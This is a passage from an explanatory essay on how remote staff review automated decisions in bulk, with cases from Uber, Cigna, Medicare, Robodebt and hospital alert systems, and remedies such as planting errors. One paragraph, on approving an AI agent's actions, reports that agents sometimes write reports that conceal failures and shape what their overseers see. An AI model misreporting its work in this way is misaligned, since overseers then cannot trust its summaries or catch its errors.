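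Helping two more people per hundred would be well worthwhile, but researchers could easily miss the improvement. A randomised trial would need about 3,200 cardiac arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. False alerts could also cancel out the benefit. If the software flagged 300 other calls for every 85 real arrests, about four in five alerts would be wrong. Dispatchers might reasonably start to discount the alerts and then ignore some of the few correct ones.

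Someone who checks gunshot alerts has much less information. If rooftop microphones pick up three bangs and software labels them as gunfire, a reviewer listens to a few seconds of audio and decides whether to send the alert to the police. A resident on the street might have seen that the bangs were fireworks, but the reviewer can't ask anyone what happened and so can't recover the information lost by working remotely.

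It is also hard to measure how well such reviewers do. Suppose the police go to 1,000 alerts that reviewers have confirmed, and find a victim, a witness or spent cartridges at 150. Some of the other 850 may also have been real shootings, because someone may have fired a gun and driven off. The selective labels problem arises again too, because no one visits the places where the reviewer dismissed the bangs as fireworks, so a real shooting there could go uncounted.

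Even if the police could establish the truth about every confirmed alert, the results would measure the software and the reviewers together. To judge the reviewers separately, an auditor would also need the alerts they rejected. The auditor could set off blanks and fireworks at known times and mix the recordings into the reviewers' normal work without telling them which were which. The share of firework alerts they rejected would be h, because the software got those alerts wrong, and the share of gunshot alerts they rejected would be f.

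Cameras that detect weapons are easier to audit, since someone can usually find out afterwards what the person was holding, but the reviewer's decision may be no easier. A reviewer who sees a boy with a dark object in his hand has to decide within seconds whether to call the police, who may arrive with guns drawn. A guard in the same building could look at the boy from another angle and perhaps see that the object was an umbrella, but a guard who thought it was a gun might have good reason not to go closer.

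## What happens when distant staff review automated decisions in bulk?

People who check gunshot or weapon alerts have to hurry because someone may be in danger. Spending another ten minutes on a rejected benefit claim endangers nobody, but the staff reviewing it may be just as rushed because software produces decisions much faster than people can read the files.

### How many files fit into an hour

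Suppose a caseworker needs six minutes to read a claim file properly, and the agency expects 30 reviews an hour. Thirty files would take three hours. If the caseworker reads some files properly and approves the rest unread, the share that gets a proper reading is at most

60 / (30 × 6) = 1/3

Suppose that the system has rejected 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and that a caseworker who reads the files reverses 60% of the wrong rejections and 2% of the right ones. Reading all 1,000 files would correct 60 errors and create 18, leaving 58. If the caseworker has time to read only a third of the files and approves the rest unread, the review corrects 20 errors and creates 6, leaving 86. The agency can still truthfully say that a person approved every rejection, but the review has reduced the number of errors by 14 instead of 42.

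The caseworker could instead spend two minutes on every file, which works if errors are quick to spot. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. In the housing case, a caseworker who had time to notice only the building firm's payments would probably be more confident in the wrong rejection than one who had read nothing.

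Reversing a decision often takes longer than confirming it. If a caseworker has an hour to review 30 files, and each reversal takes 15 minutes of written justification while a confirmation takes one click, three reversals leave 15 minutes for the other 27 files.

The default for unreviewed decisions also matters. Suppose 240 rejections arrive each day and the caseworker gets through 200. If a rejection takes effect at midnight unless someone objects, the other 40 claimants lose their money without review. If it needs a caseworker's approval first, they keep the money for now, but the queue grows by 40 a day and managers will soon want faster reviews.

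Giving staff more time to review decisions helps little if they can't act on what they find. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers dealt with job seekers directly, so distance doesn't explain these problems.

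In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number they issued, so anyone who stopped to question a debt would have fallen behind. Many staff sent notices out without a proper review.

### Why bulk review is usually remote

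Meeting people limits how many cases an overseer can handle. An officer who spends 20 minutes with each claimant can see only three an hour, regardless of the target. Without interviews, the agency can set a target of 30 an hour, send the files to any office with spare staff, and time each review to the second.

Working at a distance lets staff review decisions in bulk but doesn't force them to. The Colorado child-protection teams never met the families they discussed, yet they spent at least 15 minutes on a quarter of the reports. Contact with the people affected doesn't guarantee a careful review, as shown by the bail judges whose hearings lasted less than five minutes.

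If a plan to replace interviews with remote review also sets a higher case target, the official deciding on it should count the errors the higher target would cause, even though those errors would come from workload rather than distance.

### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

A Dutch court had to decide whether a remote review team was really making decisions. Uber used software that checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, Uber said two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Its protocols required them to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The team worked in Kraków and the drivers in other countries.

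Requiring two reviewers to agree on a deactivation should protect drivers, because either can prevent it. If each reviewer would independently clear half of the innocent drivers that the software flags, the pair would clear three-quarters of them. But if one reviewer goes along with the other, the pair would clear only half.

Four drivers who had lost their accounts challenged Uber under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lower court accepted that people had been involved. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 and treated the decisions as solely automated.

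The court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions or what qualifications and knowledge they had, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from the group that supported the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

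The ruling applied to only three of the four drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating the account, and nobody disputed this. The court considered the interview enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

So the court treated contact with the drivers as evidence that somebody had really considered the case. It did not object to the distance itself. Uber would presumably also have lost if a team in the drivers' own city had never spoken to them, and a proper phone call from Kraków might have been enough. Figures showing that the team often overruled the software could also have helped Uber. If the team had cleared 300 of every 1,000 flagged drivers, it would have been hard to call its work symbolic.

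The judgment is much weaker evidence about the quality of the team's decisions. The drivers' case was about data protection, and nobody measured how often the team cleared innocent drivers or guilty ones. The interview also doesn't show that the decision about the fourth driver was better, since that driver lost their account too.

The interview even left the fourth driver with fewer rights. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the ruling, criticises that reading because people may also need an explanation when an algorithm played a crucial part in a decision that a person finally made. Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020. On the Amsterdam court's reading, a company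 that adds a person to the process may no longer have to explain the algorithm if that person's involvement is convincing.

Uber was slow to comply with the ruling, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries a report of a similar complaint in Australia, where an Uber Eats rider lost access after his customer rating fell below 85%. A tribunal ordered the company to reinstate him because its staff had focused on the rating and hadn't considered his side.

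### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx let them reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

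A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials at a time took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month, according to an excerpt in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. Even working on nothing else for 21 eight-hour days, the director would have had about ten seconds per claim.

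At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 75 doctors working full time for two months.

An average of 1.2 seconds per denial could still include some careful reviews. Doctors could have spent 100 seconds on one denial in every 100 and a fifth of a second on each of the rest. But that would make their review of the other 99 even harder to defend.

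Cigna disputes what the figures mean. According to The Hospitalist, the company says it uses the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. In court, it called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

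If PxDx only compares codes, a doctor would add very little by looking at the same codes for longer. The doctor would need to check whether anything in the patient's file should have changed the decision. Suppose a claim for a vitamin test lists only "fatigue" as the diagnosis. The insurer doesn't cover the test for fatigue, but does cover it for a bone disease recorded in the patient's file. The software correctly applies its rule to the codes and denies the claim. A reviewer who sees only the codes would agree, but one who opened the file would reverse the denial.

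The reported times are therefore good evidence that the doctors weren't reading files, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. They also show little about whether distance affected the reviews. The doctors had never met the patients, but even a doctor who had examined a patient that morning would be unlikely to remember the bone disease while submitting 50 denials in ten seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, alleging that it had failed to give their insurance claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. He dismissed the legal claims for denied benefits because the patients had not stated enough facts, but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also dismissed from the case three patients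 whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through the algorithm. Courthouse News explains that a judge at that stage decides only whether a legal claim is plausible.

The case was still at an early stage in August 2026. One patient withdrew that month, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), both sides asked for more time to collect evidence. They had not finished arguing about whether the patients can represent a wider group, so a ruling on how Cigna's doctors reviewed claims may be a long way off.

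### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, began a six-year pilot in January 2026 that also combines software with clinical reviewers. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in six states and covers a few services, including nerve-stimulator implants and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Doctors can ask for approval in advance (prior authorisation) or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

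Private technology companies carry out the reviews. Their software can help assess a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse it. The clinician works from the medical records and other documents that the patient's doctor sends, and doesn't examine the patient. The review is remote, but if the clinician reads the records, it covers more than the software's output.

The rule on clinicians applies only to refusals, so a clinician can stop the software from wrongly refusing an implant but may never see a request that the software wrongly recommends approving. That is reasonable if refusing necessary treatment is much worse than paying for unnecessary treatment.

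The companies' pay, however, encourages refusals, because they receive a share of what Medicare saves when they prevent inappropriate care, adjusted for quality. Suppose the share is 10% and an implant costs $20,000. A refusal that stands then earns the company $2,000, and an approval earns it nothing. If one in ten wrongful refusals is reversed, and the company loses its share when that happens, it still earns an average of $1,800 per wrongful refusal. Penalties for poor quality could outweigh this, but only if Medicare detects enough of the mistakes.

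The reviewing clinician may earn the same salary whether they agree or disagree with the software. The company's incentive would then affect decisions only if the company passed it on, for instance by setting targets or asking for a written justification of each disagreement.

Lower spending would not by itself show that the reviews work. Suppose doctors in the six states implant 1,000 fewer stimulators. Perhaps 900 of the patients who went without one didn't need it, or perhaps 500 did and their doctors gave up because of the paperwork. Medicare would save the same amount in both cases.

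### Why successful appeals don't show the error rate

We can't work out how many automated decisions were wrong from the share of appeals that succeed, a figure critics of bulk review often cite. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 100 patients appeal, and 80 of them win. Even if every appeal decision was correct, we know only that 80 denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has checked the other 9,900, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.8% and 99.8%.

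Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone who was denied. Those with strong cases have more reason to try, which pushes the success rate of appeals above the error rate of denials. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can. The success rate can also change while the reviewers' work stays the same. If 80 of 100 appeals succeed and the insurer then replaces its ten-page appeal form with a button, another 300 patients with weaker cases might appeal, and 80 of them might win. The success rate would then fall from 80% to 40%.

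Some reversals also depend on new information. A reviewer might refuse a knee operation because the file contains no scan, and the patient's doctor then sends the scan with the appeal. The refusal was reasonable given the file but wrong for the patient. A high success rate for appeals could mean that reviewers read the files carelessly, or that the files leave out facts that patients and their doctors could easily supply. Giving reviewers more time per file would help only with the first problem.

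A low success rate for appeals does not prove that the original reviews were good. The people who decide appeals may be as rushed as the first reviewers, or may see the same incomplete file.

Rechecking a random sample of decisions avoids most of these problems. For example, a benefit agency could have independent doctors thoroughly check 400 randomly chosen denials. If they found 20 wrong, the estimated error rate would be about 5%, give or take roughly two percentage points.

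### What the law requires of the reviewer

In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects, with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. People who have received a decision under the contract or consent exception have the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

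The article doesn't define how much human involvement takes a decision outside the prohibition. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that European guidelines partly fill this gap by requiring the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider several sources of information. A clerk who sees only "reject" and a score of 0.91 would not meet that standard, however much time the agency allowed.

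Levitina also notes that the GDPR makes the organisation responsible for providing meaningful review but sets no quality standards for the reviewer's decisions, and that the people affected have no influence over who reviews their case. An organisation might also use the presence of a reviewer to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, and then tell people nothing about the automation.

In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A company that calculates scores therefore can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by pointing out that someone at the bank made the final decision. The Court of Justice focused on how much the score influenced the result, whereas the Amsterdam court focused on what the reviewers had done.

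Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Employers, agencies and others that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

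In *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that the AI Act leaves important gaps, including how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. They see empathy as one reason to have human oversight. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks and learns about an undiagnosed illness or younger siblings at home. But Article 14 doesn't require an overseer to have such a conversation.

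The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, comes closer by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Workers must also be able to discuss the facts and reasons behind such a decision with a contact person, and they can ask the platform to review it. The directive would have given the Uber drivers someone to talk to, but not necessarily the person who made the decision or before they lost their accounts.

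Recent American state laws focus more on the individual patient's file. In California, only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary, and must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Submitting 50 denials in ten seconds would be very hard to reconcile with either law.

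| | Must the reviewer look beyond the output? | Must anyone speak to the person affected? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, according to the guidelines | No, though people can give their point of view in some cases |
| AI Act Article 14 | It doesn't guarantee access to the full case | No |
| Platform Work Directive | It doesn't specify which records | A contact person must be available to discuss the decision |
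| California | Yes, including the clinical history | No |
| Arizona | Yes, by reviewing each case individually | No |

None of these laws requires the reviewer to meet the person before deciding or sets a minimum time per case. A reviewer who has full legal access to a 60-page medical record but only four minutes to read it may be able to use very little of it.

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. The list is not a legal interpretation, but it helps explain how an organisation can follow such rules and still review decisions poorly. Two assumptions about the technology are that a system will stay within the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three about the people who oversee it are that they know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

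The other seven assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation doesn't influence people's judgement, and that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it. They assume that overseers have the authority and the tools to disagree. They also expect explanations to improve oversight, people and machines to do better together, and human review to make up for a defective system.

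The EDPS gives examples of these but does not measure how common they are. Its most useful suggestion for bulk review, which resembles the guidance Green cited, is that organisations should presume a decision is automated when staff rely heavily on the system's recommendation. A benefit agency whose reviewers did this could no longer count their signatures as a safeguard.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

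People who use AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can end up in much the same position as Cigna's doctors. Suppose an agent tidies a customer database and asks permission to delete "340 duplicate records". Twelve of the records belong to different people who share a name, but the user sees only the agent's summary and approves it, along with 30 other requests that morning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also cites evidence that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures. This makes a summary riskier than an ordinary score, because the agent being checked also chooses what the overseer sees. The user could find the twelve customers by opening the records, but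 checking all 340 at half a minute each would take nearly three hours, which may be longer than tidying the database without the agent.

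## What improves the overrides of people who work remotely?

A remedy has to fit the reason overrides go wrong. More time would help the user who approved the deletion of 340 records without opening them, but not the clerk who sees only "reject" and a score of 0.91, because the clerk has already read everything on the screen. Researchers have tested some remedies on doctors and nurses, with mixed results, while the case for others depends mostly on argument.

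### Sending someone to look

A remote overseer who can't see enough could call on somebody who can. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, does this at its 21 hospitals in Northern California with a programme called the Advance Alert Monitor, which looks for patients on ordinary wards who may be about to get much worse. AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from a US government health agency, and the evaluation by Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe how it works:

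1. Every hour, software calculates a risk score for each patient from vital signs, laboratory tests, other illnesses and similar data. It issues an alert if the patient has at least an 8% chance of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours.
2. A specially trained nurse who works off site reads the patient's chart. If the chart supports the alert, this nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital and they go over the case together.
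3. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor. The nurse has three hours from the alert to do this.
4. The doctor decides what to do, which may mean moving the patient to intensive care or arranging palliative care.
5. The off-site nurse keeps checking the chart to make sure that the hospital has followed up.

The off-site nurse overrides the software by deciding not to pass on an alert. There should be plenty of alerts to dismiss, since 92 out of 100 patients at the threshold will get through the next 12 hours without either event. But the nurse doesn't have to settle a doubtful case from the chart alone. Similarly, in the housing example, a caseworker who noticed the odd payments from the building firm could ask an officer to phone the claimant.

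The nurses also get a manageable number of alerts. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports about 16,000 a year, which is fewer than two an hour for the whole off-site team. However, the software flags only about half of the patients who deteriorate, so the ward staff still have to notice the others themselves.

### Did the off-site nurse make the difference?

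Nineteen of the hospitals introduced the programme at different times between August 2016 and January 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare hospitals that had it with those still waiting. They looked at every stay in which a patient reached the alert threshold. Where the programme wasn't running yet, they worked out afterwards when the alert would have come. In the 15,487 stays with the programme, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% in the 28,462 stays without it. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

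The hospitals did not join in a fully random order, and they may have been improving for other reasons. Mortality hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold, so a general improvement is less likely to be the whole explanation. But Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in treatment or monitoring to explain the lower mortality, and they accept that a broad change in hospital culture could have caused it.

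Even if the programme did save lives, we can't tell how much the off-site nurse contributed. Each hospital got the software, the off-site nurse, round-the-clock rapid-response nurses with no regular patients of their own, and new procedures for palliative care, all at once. No group in the main analysis had alerts sent straight to the ward. The two pilot hospitals had shown the scores to ward clinicians, but Escobar and colleagues excluded them because those hospitals worked differently.

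Kaiser took the scores off the ward's screens to prevent alert fatigue, in which staff see so many alerts that they stop responding. The worry is reasonable, because in a study by Bedoya and colleagues, cited by Escobar and colleagues, frontline nurses largely ignored an automated score, and introducing it changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care.

Whether an off-site nurse helps depends on how ward staff would respond without one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 150 concern patients who need urgent help. Without the nurse, ward staff might act on only 100 of those 150. The nurse might dismiss half of all the alerts, including 15 of the urgent ones. If ward staff then act on 90% of the remaining urgent alerts, about 120 patients get help instead of 100. But if ward staff would have acted on 90% of the urgent alerts without the nurse, 135 patients would have got help,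 so the nurse's screening does harm.

### Alerts that go straight to the ward

A later trial shows that ward staff can respond well without a remote reviewer. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to use CONCERN or continue as usual. CONCERN's score appeared as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, visible to every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team.

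| | Advance Alert Monitor | CONCERN |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alert first | An off-site nurse | The patient's own nurses and prescribers |
| Comparison | Hospitals with and without the programme during a staggered introduction | 37 units with the system and 37 without, chosen at random |
| Whose deaths count | Patients who reached the alert threshold, within 30 days | All eligible patients, in hospital |
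| Deaths with the system | 15.8% | 0.55% |
| Deaths without it | 20.4% | 0.95% |
| Adjusted reduction in the risk of death | 16% | 36% |

The percentages for CONCERN come from NEJM Clinician, which calculates that the system prevented one death for every 250 patients. The larger reduction doesn't prove that it's better to do without a remote nurse, because the two systems use different data and the studies counted different patients. For example, CONCERN's trial excluded patients who had asked not to be resuscitated, while the Kaiser study included them.

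Rossetti and colleagues recorded only the first serious event in each stay, so a patient who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and then died there counted as a transfer, not a death. The adjusted risk of an unplanned transfer was 25% higher with CONCERN. But the extra transfers could explain the whole difference in deaths only if nearly all of those patients had later died, which is very unlikely. More probably, staff noticed sooner that patients were getting worse and transferred them in time.

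CONCERN's score depends on nurses' direct contact with patients. A nurse who notices that a patient looks paler than yesterday may have no abnormal test result to report, but will often check the patient more frequently and write more notes than the rules require. The software treats this as a sign of concern, so a doctor elsewhere in the hospital can see that the nurse is worried even if the nurse hasn't said so. Remote reviewers of benefit claims could get similar help if counter staff could easily record that something about a claim seemed wrong.

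### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Sending someone to look makes up for missing information, but people also follow wrong answers when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

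A common proposal is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that techniques of this kind, known as cognitive forcing, can reduce over-reliance on AI. In 2025 de Jong and colleagues reported the same for a version that gives people only part of the explanation. Caseworkers at the Allegheny hotline, where staff resisted many wrong scores, also made their own judgment before seeing the score, though nobody randomised the order. However, people can rely less on a system by rejecting more of its right answers, so lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean better overrides.

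*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested the effect of judging a case before seeing the AI's answer. In the trial, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The task imitated telemedicine, so participants judged patients they had never met. Half of them saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

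Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had chosen its answers so that it got steadily worse. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of each heart sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another chance to notice that something was wrong.

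Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last because of the AI's wrong answers. People who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's answers were about as accurate on those unaided judgments throughout, so the recordings had not become noticeably harder. Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly.

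Since every AI answer in the last block was wrong, accuracy there equals the detection rate, h. It was 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first. The remedy seems to have made things worse, though the evidence that it did harm is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. With 24 people in each group, the reported averages and spreads imply that a difference this large in that block would arise by chance about 9% of the time. By the same calculation, the data are hard to reconcile with an increase in h of more than about two percentage points from judging first. The test that Schlicker and colleagues report covers all four blocks and gives p = 0.037 for the two groups changing differently over time.

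In the first block, participants had the opposite problem and rejected too many correct answers. The AI was right 90% of the time and participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its wrong answers they caught.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants came to doubt themselves instead of the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the unaided answers fell from block to block, although the answers were no worse. This might explain why judging first could backfire. Someone who has just judged a heart sound normal, and then sees that a supposedly excellent system classified it as abnormal, seems to have proof of their own mistake. After 15 such disagreements, they may well start accepting the system's answers.

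The conditions were harsh. Few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and participants could not examine a patient or check vital signs. Judging first may work better for an overseer who has information the system lacks. An officer who knows that the wages belong to the claimant's brother has a specific reason to stick to that answer, unlike a physician who is unsure whether they heard a murmur.

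Having a colleague make the second decision is a simple change that might also help. If reviewers recorded their own answers and the software sent every disagreement to a colleague, nobody would have to choose between their own judgement and the machine's. The colleague could also discuss the case with the first reviewer, as the Colorado teams did with each report. The trial didn't test this arrangement, and it would add work because reviewers and systems often disagree even when the system is working well.

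When a system is breaking down, it may be better not to depend on individual reviewers at all. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can track a system's results across many cases, which a busy doctor can't. A hospital could run 100 recordings with known diagnoses through the software every morning. If it got 60 right instead of the usual 90, staff could switch it off before the first patient arrived.

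### Opening the file and asking a question

Everyone in the heart-sound trial could replay the recordings as often as they liked, so access to the raw case is not enough for good overrides. Access is still worth providing, because nobody can pick out individual mistakes from the output alone. Trials are needed to test how much of the file to provide, since a reviewer given 60 pages may miss a line that would have stood out on a single page.

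The effect of letting reviewers question the person affected is harder to assess. Interviews made the students' forecasts worse in the experiment by Dana and colleagues, but a reviewer of benefit claims could ask about one odd fact and request a document that settles it, without having to form an impression of the claimant.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 claim rejections are wrong. A caseworker reads the files and finds something odd in 150 of them, including 70 of the wrong rejections. Reversing all 150 would correct 70 errors but create 80 new ones. If the caseworker instead phones those 150 claimants and asks for proof, the calls might confirm 63 of the 70 errors and lead the caseworker to wrongly reverse two of the other 80 rejections. Errors would then fall from 100 to 39. At ten minutes each, the calls would take 25 hours, compared with 167 hours for phoning all 1,000 claimants.

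These numbers are invented, and no experiment seems to have compared reviewers who could phone people with reviewers who couldn't, using the same system and cases. Some claimants won't answer the phone, and some will send forged payslips. But the example shows why a call can be worthwhile even if interviews are generally a poor way to predict what people will do. A call might also make the caseworker care more about the claimant, as photographs of patients may have done for some radiologists, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

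The person who asks the question also has to be the one who decides, or at least has to reach the decider in time.

### Planting errors on purpose

Reviewers of an accurate system may go for days without seeing a mistake, and nobody can tell from their approvals whether they are still paying attention. An agency could check by deliberately adding wrong decisions to their queue. The software would withdraw each planted decision once the reviewer had answered, so it never affected a real claimant.

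Planting errors among a reviewer's cases is mainly a way to measure h, the share of errors the reviewer catches. An agency needs about 100 planted errors to estimate h to within ten percentage points either way, which takes 50 working days at two a day. It also needs cases it knows were decided correctly, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the results will mislead. The online workers whom Beck and colleagues tested missed most errors that required understanding the reporting rules, but an agency that planted only misspelled numbers would conclude that these workers were excellent.

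Planting errors may also change how people review. Reviewers who find a mistake every day will probably stay more alert, but they may also become more suspicious of correct decisions. For example, if 10 of 1,000 real decisions are wrong, reviewers might catch 3 errors and wrongly override 10 correct decisions without planted errors, but catch 5 and wrongly override 30 with them. Planting errors would then be worthwhile only if missing an error were at least ten times as bad as overriding a correct decision. If the planted errors taught reviewers what real mistakes look like, they might catch 5 and still wrongly override only 10. This would require telling reviewers immediately which planted errors they had missed. An experiment is needed to determine which prediction is right.

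### Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding

Many organisations ask reviewers for a written reason only when they disagree with the system, which makes agreeing easier. Beck and colleagues found that even a small burden, such as having to supply the right figure for each one rejected, can discourage disagreement. Requiring reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing would remove this pressure.

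Having to answer for their work as a whole helped people in the flight simulator experiment that Cummings describes. That isn't quite the same as having to give a reason for each decision. Reviewers who must write a reason 200 times a day will soon start pasting in the same sentence.

The wording of the question could make it harder to paste in an answer. A caseworker can answer "Why do you agree?" with "income too high". To answer "Which document shows that this money belongs to the claimant?", the caseworker in the housing example would need to return to the bank statements. The caseworker might still uphold the rejection, but would at least have to look at the relevant entry.

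The main drawback of requiring written reasons is the time they take. If each reason takes two minutes, a caseworker with 30 files an hour would spend the whole hour writing reasons. An agency could instead ask for reasons on every override and on a random tenth of agreements, without saying in advance which agreements. A caseworker who overrode three decisions and agreed with 27 would then spend about 12 minutes writing. Agreeing would still be a little easier than disagreeing, but a caseworker who agreed without reading the file might have to give a reason.

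### Smaller caseloads

Cutting the caseload gives reviewers time to read each file properly, but it won't prevent every failure. Participants in the heart-sound trial could listen for as long as they liked and still followed the failing AI.

Hiring three times as many caseworkers is expensive, so an agency might prefer to review fewer decisions and choose them better. In the earlier example of 1,000 rejections, reading a random third of the files left 86 errors, and reading all of them left 58. If 70 of the 100 wrong rejections are among the third with the least certain scores, reading only those files corrects 42 errors and creates about 5, which leaves 63, nearly as few as reading every file.

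The other 667 rejections would then go out without human review. An agency that did this openly would have to treat them as solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The agency may therefore find it legally safer to have someone click "approve" on each one, even though this corrects no errors.

Choosing cases by score also makes reviewers depend on the software's estimate of when it might be wrong, much as Waymo's agents see only the situations that a car flags. The woman's claim scored 0.91 and would never have reached a caseworker. Reviewing a random sample of the confident rejections would catch only a few such mistakes, but the agency could use it to estimate how many there were.
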